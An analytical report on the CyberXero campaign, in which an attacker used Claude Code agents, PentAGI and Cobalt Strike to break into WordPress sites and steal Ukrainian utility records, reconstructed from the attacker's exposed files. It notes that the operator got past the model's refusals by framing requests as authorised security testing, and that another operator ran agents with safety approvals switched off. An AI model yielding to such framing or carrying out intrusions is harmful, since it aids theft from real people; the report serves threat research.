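# The role of Claude Code in CyberXero's 2026 WordPress intrusion campaign

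## The campaign and how it came to light

CyberXero is the codename of a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly several, who in 2026 broke into WordPress websites and stole personal data from organisations in Ukraine. The security company SOCRadar made the case public on 6 October 2026. The intruder's tools included Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Later press accounts consistently put the theft at more than 628,000 records on Ukrainians. The intruder gained access to the controls of 429 WordPress sites.

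SOCRadar sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, leaked data and the weak points that a client's own systems expose to the internet. Its Threat Research Unit writes about criminal operations on the company's blog, where it published its account of this campaign, *CyberXero: An AI-Augmented Initial Access Broker Targeting Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The blog also promotes the company's products, as is normal in an industry where vendors do much of the public research on cybercrime. This is no reason to disbelieve the findings, but it gives SOCRadar an interest in telling a striking story.

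*CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026), the fullest press account, reports SOCRadar's assessment that a Russian-speaking, financially motivated initial access broker, active since at least July 2026, was behind the campaign. The assessment doesn't establish the broker's nationality or any tie to the Russian state. The earliest activity SOCRadar could date was in July, so the operation may be older. "CyberXero" is a codename for a body of activity and doesn't identify a person.

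### What an access broker sells

An initial access broker breaks into computer systems and sells the access to others. The business exists because extortion has split into specialised jobs. Kreza (2025), in *SocGholish from loader and C2 activity to RansomHub deployment*, describes ransomware operations (gangs that lock a victim's files and demand payment) in which brokers, malware suppliers and the people who work inside a breached network each do a separate part. The broker acts first, and other people do much of any damage later, so it is hard to say how much harm the broker's break-in caused.

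24 Канал's *Российские хакеры продают доступ к сетям, шпионящим за оборонным сектором Украины*, a Ukrainian news story from August 2026, covers a different Russian broker and calls the access it sells "entry tickets" to IT systems. According to the security company CloudSEK, whose investigation the story reports, that group sold access to extortion gangs and also spied on Ukraine's defence sector for Russian intelligence. One group can therefore work both for profit and for a state. SOCRadar assesses CyberXero as commercially motivated, though a broker with access to Ukrainian energy companies might attract more than one kind of buyer.

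WordPress is the most widely used software for building websites. Every WordPress site has a private admin panel where the owner edits pages, manages user accounts and installs add-ons. An intruder who gets into the panel controls the site and can create a new account, change what visitors see, or alter a shop's checkout page to collect card details.

A web shell gives deeper access. It is a small program that an intruder leaves on the web server, the computer that hosts the site, to run commands there later. It is valuable to a broker because it keeps working even if the owner changes every password and repairs the original flaw, until somebody finds the file and deletes it. A buyer can therefore use the access weeks after the break-in without repeating it.

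### From chatbot to coding agent

The case made news because it involved a coding agent. A coding agent and a chatbot may run on the same language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, but they differ in what the software around the model allows it to do. Wordfence, which makes security software for WordPress, explains the difference in *Pushing Boundaries With Claude Code* (2025). In a chat, a person writes something, the model replies, and nothing else happens. An agent takes a request, makes a plan and carries it out over several steps, revising the plan as it sees the output of each one. It can run for seconds or for hours.

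When a test fails in ordinary programming work, Claude Code opens the files on the programmer's computer, edits them, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. The programmer can watch, approve each step or do something else. A chatbot, by contrast, suggests a correction that the programmer has to copy into the right file and try out.

Much of breaking into computers follows the same loop of running a tool, reading the output and choosing what to try next, whether it is done illegally or by hired testers. CyberXero set up Claude Code with 51 specialised agents, each an instance of the model with its own job. The number of agents doesn't show how much of the intrusion they carried out, which is harder to determine.

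### Two campaigns at once

In a passage that The Hacker News quotes, SOCRadar describes the same operator running "two pipelines", one global and automated and the other "curated" and manual.

The WordPress campaign was opportunistic, targeting WordPress sites and online shops worldwide for access and payment data. Software tested long lists of sites for publicly known security flaws. Sites fell victim because they had not yet installed the fixes, and it hardly mattered who owned them. An intruder can succeed this way even when the odds of breaking into any one site are poor, because the software tries so many.

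In the Ukrainian campaign, by contrast, the operator first chose an organisation in energy, utilities or other critical infrastructure, and then looked for a way in. The operator started with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of an organisation's systems face the internet, what software they run and where they might be weak, and then tried to break in. "Manual" here means that a person steered the work from one target to the next, not that the person worked without AI.

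One of the targets was a heating provider in Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. Пушкар (2026), in *Витік даних 628 тис. українців*, a Ukrainian account of the case, puts its subscribers at 564,000, which would make this one utility the source of a very large share of the stolen records. Many Ukrainian cities heat their housing from central plants, so a heating company holds files on a large share of the households in its city. However, a customer database is separate from the systems that run the boilers and pumps. SOCRadar reports the theft of records as confirmed, and the phrase "critical infrastructure" in the title does not mean that anyone interfered with the heat.

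SOCRadar says it confirmed victims in four countries. In Ukraine, it found that the intruder had exfiltrated (copied out) data from four organisations. It also confirmed that the intruder had compromised systems in Poland, China and the Netherlands, but whether the intruder took anything there is not established.

### The exposed directory

SOCRadar learned all this because the attacker made the basic mistake of leaving the live working directory of their own Linux workstation exposed on the internet. A web server can be set to show visitors a list of the files in a folder, and people often turn this on to move files between machines. If the server faces the internet and requires no password, anyone who comes across the address can read everything in the folder. Security companies scan the internet for such open directories, and SOCRadar found the attacker's.

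The Hacker News lists what was in it:

- logs of AI sessions, the running record of the operator's work with the model;
- scripts containing tokens in plain text, a token being a digital key that lets a program into a service;
- toolkits for exploiting security flaws;
- the output of reconnaissance, that is, what the scans had found;
- configuration files for the AI agents, which set up each one for its job;
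- data stolen from victims.

The session logs and stolen data are better evidence than most intrusions leave behind. Investigators usually have to infer an attacker's methods from traces on the victim's systems, such as a strange file or an odd log entry. It is nearly impossible to tell from those traces whether a human or a language model typed a given command. Session logs can show what the operator asked for and how the model responded, including when it refused. Without them, people outside Anthropic would have little evidence of Claude Code's role. The stolen files show that a theft took place, even if the logs are inaccurate.

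The exposed directory is also an incomplete record of the campaign. It belonged to the attacker's workstation, one of eight separate nodes that SOCRadar counts in the infrastructure. The others include servers for preparing and delivering malicious files, a scanner that picked out targets, and machines for making money from the access. The directory was still in use when it was exposed, so it covers the operation only partway through. It provides little evidence of who bought access, how much they paid, or what they did with it.

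SOCRadar's researchers have plenty of experience with finds like this. In July 2026 the company's *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026) described another group, linked to China, that also dealt in access through web shells and had left its toolkit, logs and target lists open to the internet for 22 days. Other SOCRadar reports from that year draw on a toolkit recovered from a WordPress botnet and on an exposed server from a campaign against government systems. This method is biased, though, because it only catches intruders who fail to secure their own files. More careful criminals using the same AI tools would leave no folder to find, and it is hard to say whether they would use the tools better, worse or in much the same way.

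### From July to November

The public record of the case is short.

- July 2026: SOCRadar dates CyberXero's earliest known activity to this month. By 18 July, according to CyCognito (2026), a security company, somebody had published a working demonstration of the WordPress flaws that feature in the campaign.
- 6 October: SOCRadar publishes its analysis.
- 12 October: the trade press picks it up. The Hacker News calls the campaign ongoing. The same day brings Paganini (2026), in *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records*, and Jungco (2026), in *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft*.
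- 13 October: Пушкар's article appears in Ukraine. It is the latest account of the case to have surfaced.
- Mid-November: the latest articles on SOCRadar's blog include no follow-up on CyberXero.

The closeness of the July dates doesn't establish that the published demonstration prompted the campaign, because "at least July" includes the weeks before 18 July as well as those after.

CyberXero's campaign is easy to confuse with a separate case from the month before, which also involved Claude, Ukraine and a Russian connection. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reported on 11 September that Anthropic had found a hacking group using Claude to spy on Ukrainian government agencies and military drone makers, as well as on organisations elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic said its identification of that group fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard,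 which the United States and Britain tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The September group sought secrets, whereas CyberXero sought money. Anthropic reported the September case itself, while the evidence for CyberXero's campaign comes from files the attacker left exposed.

### One source, many headlines

Everything public about CyberXero comes from one analysis by one company, SOCRadar. The details here come from press reports of that analysis, mainly an article in The Hacker News that quotes SOCRadar directly. The other articles provide little independent confirmation. Пушкар's credits SOCRadar by name, and Paganini's and Jungco's use the same codename and the same count of records. The figure of 628,000 in all four articles therefore comes from a single count. If SOCRadar misread a log or counted some people twice, every later story would repeat the error.

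The organisations in Ukraine, Poland, China and the Netherlands could check at least some of the claims against their own systems. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, and the police could also check some of them. The Hacker News cites no confirmation from any of these parties, and none has appeared in English or Ukrainian news coverage since. That silence is only weak evidence against the story, because companies are slow to announce that they have lost customers' data, and a country at war has reasons to say little about breaches at its energy firms. For now, the identification of CyberXero, the list of victims and the description of the two campaigns all rest on SOCRadar's reading of the attacker's files.

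## Which parts of the work Claude Code did

SOCRadar found two AI systems in the attacker's setup, and only one of them was Claude Code. It ran on the attacker's main workstation, the Linux machine whose working directory lay open on the internet. According to The Hacker News, the operator gave it 51 specialised agents and used them for four kinds of work:

- scanning, which means testing many systems automatically for known weaknesses;
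- exploit chaining, which means combining several flaws into a single route into a system;
- reconnaissance;
- post-exploitation, the trade's word for whatever an intruder does after getting in, such as exploring the network, gaining wider permissions or copying files.

This list gives purposes without specifying what the agent did for each one. An agent assigned to scanning might pick the targets, write the scanning program, start a program that somebody else wrote, or just sort the results. An attacker who needs a model to write the program depends on it far more than one who uses it to sort the results.

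### The second AI system

The other system was PentAGI, an open-source AI agent for penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Anyone can download it and run it on their own server. CyberXero connected PentAGI to Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that penetration testers use to imitate attackers and that criminals have long used for real attacks. PentAGI ran on Cobalt Strike's central server, which sends instructions to the programs an intruder has planted on victims' computers. It generated payloads, the malicious programs that an intruder delivers to a victim, and ran the same kinds of tests it would run for a hired penetration tester.

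PentAGI used a language model running on an AI company's servers. The Hacker News says it connected through "an AI provider API", an interface that such a company sells to developers, but doesn't name the company there. If it was Anthropic, Claude's part in the campaign went beyond Claude Code, and if it was a competitor, Anthropic had no way to see or stop that part of the operation.

The Claude model behind Claude Code is also unidentified. The program can run on several Claude models, which differ considerably in ability and price, and the description of CyberXero's setup names only the program. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse offers a loose hint. InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026) summarises the report, saying that most of the cases Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet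 and Opus models, and that none of the malicious hacking involved the newest ones, Fable and Mythos. CyberXero was active for part of that period, but the report describes operations that Anthropic had already caught, so it can't show which model this attacker used. Knowing the model would help in judging the risk, because a campaign that ran on a small, cheap model would be easier for other criminals to copy than one that needed the best model available.

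### From choosing targets to selling access

The published findings assign some stages of the operation clearly and others hardly at all.

| Stage | Who or what did it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A separate scanner machine in the WordPress campaign; a human in the Ukrainian one | Whether Claude Code suggested or ranked targets |
| Scanning | Claude Code, together with automated software | Whether the model wrote the software, started it or both |
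| Entry | Claude Code, for exploit chaining; a human in the Ukrainian campaign | How much Claude Code helped the human |
| Keeping access | Automated software planted the web shells; PentAGI generated payloads | Whether Claude Code directed the planting |
| Reconnaissance | Claude Code | Which of the two campaigns it worked on |
| Taking data | Not stated | Whether a human, a script or an agent copied the files |
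| Selling access | Not stated | Whether any AI system played a part |

The scanner that picked out targets was a different machine from the workstation where Claude Code ran. SOCRadar's description of the scanner, as The Hacker News relays it, doesn't tie it to a language model, and it wouldn't need one. To find sites that run a given version of WordPress, a scanner can send the same request to a long list of addresses and keep the ones whose responses match that version.

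Claude Code may have written the script that did most of CyberXero's scanning, rather than scanning the sites itself. A single automated run covered thousands of sites, and a conventional program does this faster and more cheaply than a language model, which takes seconds and costs money for every request. A model is more useful for writing the program or repairing it after it fails. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, found traces of this kind of help in another attacker's files. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* describes that investigation and reports that more than 200 of the 6,360 files on the attacker's server show strong signs that an AI system helped to write them. The attacker's tools then scanned over 650,000 systems. No comparable count of AI-written files has appeared for CyberXero's campaign.

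Exploit chaining may have been the most skilled task on Claude Code's list, but the operator of the WordPress campaign relied on publicly known flaws, and one well-known chain, which joined two flaws in WordPress itself, was available ready-made. The Hacker News reported in July that WordPress had issued a fix and pushed it out through automatic updates, and that within days other people had published an explanation of the flaws and working demonstration code. An attacker could start from that code. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, had used an OpenAI model, not Claude Code, to discover the part of the chain that made the news. His *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the cost at $25. Claude Code probably adapted public code to work reliably against many different sites and joined it to other tools, which can take a person days but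 is much easier than finding a new flaw.

Some of the break-ins didn't need a chain. *WordPress security warnings*, Koudal's page for users of the security add-on WP Security Ninja, summarises SOCRadar's findings and lists bugs in add-ons and guessing common passwords among the ways in. He doesn't attribute any of these methods to an agent, a script or a person.

Koudal is equally neutral about how the intruder kept access. The operation left behind new administrator accounts and web shells among a site's add-ons. The automated run planted 32 web shells in about a minute, or about one every two seconds. A script could easily keep up that pace, but a model that had to read each site's response and decide on its next step would struggle to, unless many copies of it worked in parallel. So a script probably planted the shells, although Claude Code may have written or launched it.

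Claude Code most plausibly contributed to the Ukrainian campaign through reconnaissance. Studying an energy company from outside produces a mass of scan results, technical documents and lists of machines, and language models are good at reading through such material to find what matters. SOCRadar credits Claude Code with reconnaissance and separately describes the Ukrainian campaign as heavy on reconnaissance. It is reasonable to guess that Claude Code did some of that work, but the reconnaissance agents could have worked on online shops instead.

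The operator had set up machines for making money, but very little is public about the selling. No published evidence shows that CyberXero used a language model to write advertisements or translate messages to buyers, though a broker could do so.

### What "orchestration" means here

The Hacker News describes Claude Code as the operation's "AI orchestration layer", sitting on top of common attack tools. In software, orchestrating means starting other programs in the right order and passing the results of one to the next. Engineers use the word both when a model chooses each tool based on what the last one found and when it starts a fixed sequence that a person designed, so we can't tell from the term who made the decisions.

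The figure of 51 is also hard to interpret, because setting up a specialised agent takes little more than writing a set of instructions. An operator can easily accumulate dozens, including some that never run. SOCRadar found the configurations in the attacker's folder, which is good evidence that the operator prepared 51 roles but isn't evidence that 51 agents worked at the same time. Koudal's wording, "up to 51 AI agents", is more careful than that of most headlines.

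Claude Code can run several agents in parallel. A developer who looks for security flaws in WordPress add-ons so that their makers can fix them describes at anchor.host how Claude Code sends out several sub-agents at once, which together read every file of an add-on. This approach suits any large job that splits into independent parts, and CyberXero may have done something similar. The start and end times of the sessions in the attacker's logs would show how many agents ran at once.

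Other investigations have found that people supervised AI agents to very different degrees. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used "human-approved" AI workflows against an estimated 62 organisations, which suggests that a person signed off on what the agents proposed. CloudSEK found an operator who ran Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and two open-source agents with every safety approval switched off. The operator gave them tasks and followed their progress through a messaging app. In the September espionage case, Anthropic could describe the human role from its own records. According to h.ua's *Anthropic* (2026), the operator stepped in mostly to fine-tune the reusable instructions that Claude Code followed.

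All of these attackers used agents, and they differ mainly in how much the human did. The only evidence of this for CyberXero is SOCRadar's contrast between an automated campaign and a manual one. "Automated" could describe an agent that decides what to do next or a script that follows fixed steps. The number of agents doesn't show which it was, since one unsupervised agent has more autonomy than 51 that wait for a person's approval.

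### Who copied the Ukrainian records

The headlines connect Claude Code most firmly with the theft of Ukrainian data, the stage where the published evidence for its role is weakest. Paganini credits the 51 agents with the theft in his headline, but in his summary he writes only that CyberXero used them to support its attacks. Jungco links Claude Code to the data theft in her headline and, in her summary, to attacks that exposed the records. Both summaries could be accurate even if no agent copied any files.

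SOCRadar's list of four tasks doesn't include exfiltration by name, but it could fall under post-exploitation, which covers copying data among other things. It is therefore unclear from the list whether CyberXero's agents copied data or only explored networks that a person had already entered.

A second piece of evidence is that the stolen files were in the working directory of the machine that ran Claude Code, next to its session logs. This shows that the data reached the attacker's workstation, where an agent could have handled it. But a person who copied the files by hand would have left them in the same place.

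But SOCRadar itself describes the Ukrainian campaign as curated and manual. Most of the stolen records seem to come from this campaign, judging by Пушкар's figure for the Kharkiv heating provider, one of its hand-picked targets. A person directing an attack can still have an agent copy a database, but so much human involvement makes the headline claim that a swarm of agents stole the records look doubtful.

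Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America as among the first the company had seen in which AI agents carried out attacks from initial access to data exfiltration. No claim this direct about who copied the data supports the headlines about CyberXero. The logs could provide direct evidence. An entry showing an agent copying files at a time that matches the date on a stolen file would come close to settling the question for that victim.

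Based on the public evidence, Claude Code had a substantial role in preparing and running the attacks on WordPress sites and probably some role in studying Ukrainian targets. It may also have helped take the Ukrainian data, but this is unproven.

### What session logs can and cannot establish

Session logs record the agent's actions and their output in order, alongside the requests that prompted them. In its own investigation, CloudSEK recovered the operator's typed requests from the agents' transcripts. Investigators can use such requests to tell whether the person asked for a specific action or set a broad goal and left the method to the agent.

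The model refused some of CyberXero's requests, and CyberXero got past some of these refusals by presenting the work as authorised security testing. An attacker who works to overcome a refusal presumably wanted the model's help with that step, so the refusals help show how the work was divided. It is harder to judge how much they slowed the operation without knowing how often the model refused and what the attacker did in the meantime.

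Output is better evidence of what succeeded than requests, which show only what the attacker tried. The execution logs in the files that Cisco Talos examined were complete enough to count results, and ThreatRoundup reports that one attack worked on 24 of the 13,028 servers in the log. The raw response from a victim's server is stronger evidence than a language model's summary of it, because the model can misread a result or report success too early.

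Group-IB, another security company, ran into this limit with an exposed server that belonged to a Russian-speaking attacker. According to IntelFusions' *Exposed server spills hacker's 14 months of attacks* (2026), many of Group-IB's findings rest on recorded commands and not on independent proof of a break-in. Group-IB could go further for one Romanian organisation because the server also held settings from the organisation's firewall, which included an account name that the attacker's script creates when it succeeds. SOCRadar faces a similar limit wherever CyberXero's folder holds only a log of an attack and none of the victim's data.

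The logs may also be incomplete. Group-IB's researchers copied 35 of 457 files before the server went offline. SOCRadar's findings on CyberXero likewise depend on how much of the folder its researchers copied, and on whether the operator had deleted older sessions. An attacker's conversations with AI systems can also be spread over several machines. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar traced two groups of extortionists through seven exposed servers. CyberXero's second AI system, PentAGI, ran on a different server from Claude Code, so logs from the workstation would probably contain less about it. They would also leave out anything the operator did in a chatbot on a phone, or without AI.

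An attacker's skill is difficult, though not always impossible, to judge from a log. Researchers at OALABS, a malware research group, reviewed more than a thousand AI sessions from one attacker, identified the person and judged them a novice. ZN.ua's *Хакер-новачок зламав 14 компаній за допомогою Claude і Codex*, a Ukrainian account of that case, reports that the beginner broke into 14 companies and that AI did most of the work. With that many sessions, a reader can see which basic things a person has to ask about. Requests are still an uncertain guide, because an expert may ask a model for a simple script to save ten minutes, and in the log this looks the same as a beginner asking for something they couldn't do.

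The evidence of CyberXero's skill is mixed. Running eight machines, two AI systems and Cobalt Strike takes some competence, or a lot of help from the AI. Leaving the working directory open to the internet is a beginner's mistake, but experienced criminals make it too.

How much Claude Code added depends on what the same person would have done without it, which even complete logs can't show. Some of what CyberXero used was available anyway. The WordPress flaws were public, a working demonstration of one exploit chain was free to download, and Cobalt Strike and PentAGI are separate products. A capable attacker could have put these together by hand, perhaps more slowly and against fewer sites, while a less capable one might have given up at the first error message. Because this attacker could turn to Claude Code when something broke, the logs can't show which of these would have happened without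 it.

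## What the published figures measure

Accounts of the CyberXero case usually report 429 WordPress admin panels and 628,000 stolen records together, as The Hacker News does in the one-sentence summary of its article. The panels are from the WordPress campaign, but most of the records are from the Ukrainian one, and no published evidence connects those records to the 429 sites. Readers who see the two figures together could easily conclude that Claude Code stole all 628,000 records through those sites.

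| Figure | What it counts | Campaign | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,708 | Targets that the attacker's software scanned | WordPress | One run, date unpublished |
| 429 | Admin panels the software got into | WordPress | The same run |
| 32 | Web shells planted afterwards | WordPress | 61 seconds |
| Over 628,000 | Records taken from four Ukrainian organisations | Mostly Ukrainian | Unpublished |
| 564,073 | Subscriber records from Kharkiv's heating provider, part of the 628,000 | Ukrainian | Unpublished |

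### One run against 4,708 targets

The WordPress figures come from SOCRadar's analysis of the exposed directory and describe a single run of the attacker's software. The 61 seconds cover only the planting of the web shells. The scan's duration is unknown, so the figures don't mean that CyberXero went through thousands of sites in a minute.

The published figures cover only part of the campaign, which lasted from at least July into October. That left time for many more runs against other lists, or against the same list with better tools. If the count of 429 is accurate, it is a minimum for the whole campaign.

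The press reports say the run "confirmed" access to the panels, which seems to mean that the attacker's software tested whether it had got in and recorded a success 429 times. No account mentions SOCRadar checking the results with the panels' owners. Attack software sometimes gets this wrong, because a site can respond in a way that looks like success, and some researchers run decoy sites that let intruders in on purpose.

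The 429 panels may belong to fewer than 429 victims, since one company can own several sites. Дунаев (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site Главпост in *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев*, reports that SOCRadar's analysis mentions more than 40 organisations worldwide. That number may include organisations that the attacker only studied, so it can't be used as a count of the 429 sites' owners.

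### How good is a success rate of 9%?

The run got into 429 of 4,708 targets, or about 9.1%. No published account explains how those targets got onto the list, so it is unclear whether that rate is impressive.

CyberXero had a separate scanner for picking out targets of interest, so the list had probably already been filtered. If the scanner had examined 100,000 sites (an invented number) and kept only the 4,708 that seemed vulnerable, the 429 break-ins would amount to about 0.4% of the sites examined. The attack would also have failed on ten out of every eleven sites that looked vulnerable, which is a fairly poor result. If the operator had instead chosen 4,708 WordPress sites at random, breaking into one in eleven would be alarming.

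Comparing CyberXero's success rate with those in other cases doesn't show why they differ. In the case Cisco Talos investigated, one attack worked on 24 of 13,028 servers, or about 0.2%. CyberXero's rate is about fifty times higher, but that could reflect a better list of targets, a flaw that was easier to exploit or a more skilled attacker.

The date of the run also affects how to interpret the success rate. WordPress released emergency updates for the chain of flaws known as wp2shell on 17 July, according to Mishcon's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* (2026), a law firm's notice about the attacks. An intruder needs no password to use these flaws, so before the update even a site with no add-ons and a strong password was exposed. More sites had the fix each week after its release. A 9.1% success rate in late July would therefore be much less surprising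 than the same rate in September, when an attacker would have needed a well-filtered list of sites or other ways in.

CyberXero had other ways in, including password guessing and a flaw, named by The Hacker News, in an add-on called Support Board. The 429 successes may therefore come from several methods. Without a breakdown, nobody outside SOCRadar can work out how well each method worked, including any exploit chaining that Claude Code helped with.

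### Thirty-two web shells in 61 seconds

The 32 web shells amount to about 7.5% of the 429 panels, if each went onto a different site, and to about 0.7% of the original targets. There are several possible reasons for the drop from 429 to 32:

- Some hosting companies stop anyone from adding program files through the admin panel, even the owner.
- Some of the accounts that the intruder controlled may not have had full rights.
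- The operator may have chosen the 32 most valuable sites, or stopped the run early.
- An admin account may have been enough to sell, with no need for a web shell.

If the software tried to plant a web shell on all 429 sites, it failed more than nine times out of ten, but if it tried only 32, it never failed.

Thirty-two web shells in a minute is an average of one every 1.9 seconds. The timing still makes a prepared script the more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out agents working separately, because 32 of the 51 available could each have spent most of the minute on a single site. The press accounts give only the total, and the exact times in the attacker's logs would help distinguish the two explanations. A script working through a list tends to finish its jobs at fairly regular intervals, while separate agents would probably finish in irregular bunches.

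### One utility supplies most of the records

The figure of 628,000 covers four Ukrainian organisations, but nearly all of it comes from one, a heating provider in Kharkiv. Пушкар gives about 564,000 subscribers for the provider, and Дунаев gives the exact number of subscriber records, 564,073. Both take the figure from SOCRadar.

A file of 564,073 accounts is plausible if the company's records covered nearly all of pre-war Kharkiv. The city had about 1.4 million inhabitants before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, which makes roughly 560,000 households, assuming 2.5 people in each. This rough match doesn't prove that the theft happened.

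If it holds, just under 90% of the stolen records came from the heating provider. The other three organisations accounted for about 64,000 records, an average of about 21,000 each. The headline total therefore mostly measures the size of one company's customer base. Copying a large database takes no more skill than copying a small one, and breaking into a village utility instead would have yielded far fewer records for much the same work.

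The total also depends on what is counted. Дунаев lists another 213,340 entries from the heating provider's login logs, which hold dates and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device's connection to the internet). Adding them to the subscriber records would bring this one company to 777,413, well above the published total of 628,000 for all four organisations. The published total must therefore exclude most or all of the login entries. This is sensible, because one customer who logs in every month produces twelve entries a year. Including the login entries would have raised the total to more than 841,000.

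### Records are not people

Пушкар's and Дунаев's headlines both refer to the data of 628,000 Ukrainians, while The Hacker News refers more precisely to records tied to Ukrainian individuals. A heating account normally belongs to a home, so someone who owns two flats may appear twice and a family of four may appear once. Some people may also be customers of more than one of the four organisations, and no report says whether SOCRadar removed duplicates.

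If each record names only the account holder, the records probably name somewhat fewer than 628,000 people, though more people than that live at the listed addresses. Many residents have left Kharkiv since 2022, so some addresses will be out of date.

The Kharkiv records contained personal data, home addresses and account numbers, according to Дунаев. SOCRadar warned about the combination of names and addresses, which indicates that the personal data included names. None of the reports lists bank cards or passwords among the data, though Дунаев advises customers to change their passwords as a precaution. There is no detailed public information about what the other three organisations lost.

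### Which campaign the records came from

The 628,000 records are commonly but wrongly linked to the 429 panels. The mistake is easy to make because The Hacker News describes the worldwide attacks on WordPress just before the data thefts, which it attributes simply to "the campaign". Further down, however, the article lists the Kharkiv heating provider among the targets of the Ukrainian campaign, in which the operator relied on deep reconnaissance and manual exploitation.

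That settles the source of just under 90% of the records. The remaining 64,000 or so came from the other three organisations, which the published accounts don't link to a campaign. Those organisations may also have been hand-picked targets, or they may have been Ukrainian owners of WordPress sites that the automated software happened to reach. The WordPress campaign could therefore be the source of at most about a tenth of the total.

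No account describes how the operator got into the heating provider. The provider's own website may have run on WordPress and been the point of entry, but even then, the 564,073 records would have come from that one site rather than from the hundreds of others.

A person chose a heating company and took most of the stolen records from it, with an uncertain amount of help from Claude Code. In a separate operation, automated software broke into at least 429 WordPress sites. That campaign sought access and payment data, but nobody has published a count of stolen card details, and it is unclear what the sites' owners and customers lost.

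Besides the four Ukrainian organisations that lost data, Дунаев counts seven energy and utility companies that CyberXero studied but is not confirmed to have broken into. They include the national grid operator and the country's largest private energy group. SOCRadar names neither. Some Ukrainian outlets identify them as Ukrenergo and DTEK, but the companies had not confirmed this by 13 October. These seven don't belong on the list of victims, though the lack of a confirmed break-in doesn't prove that every attempt failed.

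### What the theft means for people in Kharkiv

The most likely harm is fraud. A caller who knows a customer's address and account number can convincingly pose as the heating company and ask for card details to settle an invented debt. Дунаев advises people who get such a call to hang up and ring the number on an official bill.

SOCRadar also warns that a name combined with a home address puts particular people at risk, not only their money. Kharkiv is close to the Russian border and has been under attack for years. Anyone looking for a certain soldier, official or journalist could search the file for a name and find that person's home address, which, unlike a password, is very hard to change. If the login entries can be matched to accounts, they may add to the risk, because an IP address gives a rough location and could suggest that the customer now lives abroad and the flat is empty.

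The number of people harmed is unknown. By mid-October, SOCRadar had found no sign that anyone had sold or published the records, but other people could have copied the stolen files from the attacker's open directory. Customers also had no public confirmation by then that their data was in the file.

### The missing figures

Several unpublished numbers would say more about the campaign than those in the headlines:

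- The number of accesses sold. No public account documents a completed sale.
- The money earned. Control of a busy online shop is worth far more to a criminal than control of an abandoned blog, and the 429 panels could be mostly one or the other.
- The number of sites where access lasted. Some owners may have found the intruder's accounts and web shells within hours, and others may still have them.
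- The number of runs, with the targets and successes in each. One run may be the attacker's best, and a record of all of them would show whether the success rate rose as the tools improved or fell as owners installed the update.
- The number of Ukrainian organisations that the operator tried and failed to enter. Four thefts and seven companies without a confirmed break-in would suggest a success rate of about a third, but only if those eleven were the whole list, and the exposed directory may not have held all of it.

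SOCRadar may be able to work out some figures, such as the number of runs, from the files it copied. The sales would more likely have left traces on the attacker's other machines, in private messages or on criminal forums. Only the sites' owners or hosting companies can properly check how long access lasted.

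## How Anthropic responded and what its records show

Anthropic is not known to have commented publicly on CyberXero. As of early December 2026, it was also not known to have banned the operator's accounts or been in contact with the victims. It is unclear whether SOCRadar warned Anthropic before publishing its analysis.

Anthropic may still have acted against the operator. A ban becomes public only if the company or the banned person mentions it, and Anthropic publishes only some of the misuse it finds. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's latest selection, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes only the cases the company considers most notable and novel. A broker who used publicly known flaws against WordPress sites might not have qualified. On 12 October The Hacker News called the campaign ongoing, so if Anthropic had banned the operator by then, the ban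 hadn't ended the operation. The operator could have continued with a new account or without Claude.

Two Anthropic announcements from the same weeks do not appear to be responses to the campaign. Anthropic published the misuse report on 10 September, almost four weeks before SOCRadar went public. The group in it that most resembles CyberXero is GTG-50020 (short for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI), a Russian-speaking criminal operation that used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI. But GTG-50020 targeted hotel-booking platforms, financial technology and AI companies, and Anthropic mentions no Ukrainian utilities among its targets. On 7 October, the day after SOCRadar's publication, the trade press reported that Anthropic was giving vetted security teams wider access to Claude. That programme was already running in August, and no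 evidence links its expansion to this case.

### What a provider can see

SOCRadar got its session logs because an attacker was careless, but Anthropic routinely receives much of the same material. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and the Claude model runs on servers elsewhere, so at each step the program sends the model the conversation so far, along with any file contents and command output the model needs. A provider that keeps these exchanges can read what the user asked for, what the model refused to do and often what a victim's server sent back.

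The provider also has information that the attacker's own folder might not contain, such as when someone opened the account, how they paid, where they logged in from and which other accounts share those details. In one case from the September report, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies, intermediary computers that hide a user's real IP address. A network of accounts that the company had already banned used the same proxies.

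Anthropic used conversations to identify two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

Records of this kind could settle open questions about CyberXero, including which model the operator used, how many of the 51 agents ran at once and whether an agent copied the Ukrainian data. The attacker's scripts contained tokens in plain text. If one was for Claude, Anthropic could easily use it to find the account, but it isn't publicly known which services the tokens opened.

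### What it can miss

Anthropic sees only what passes through its models. If Claude Code wrote the program that planted the web shells and the operator later started it by hand, the conversation would contain the program but no record of the 61 seconds in which it ran. Anthropic also would not see private messages to buyers, or PentAGI's work if that system used a competitor's model.

CyberXero's copy of Claude Code might not have used Claude. The program normally runs a Claude model, but Anthropic mentions people using it with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. No published evidence suggests that CyberXero did this, but if the operator did, Anthropic would have had few or no conversations to examine.

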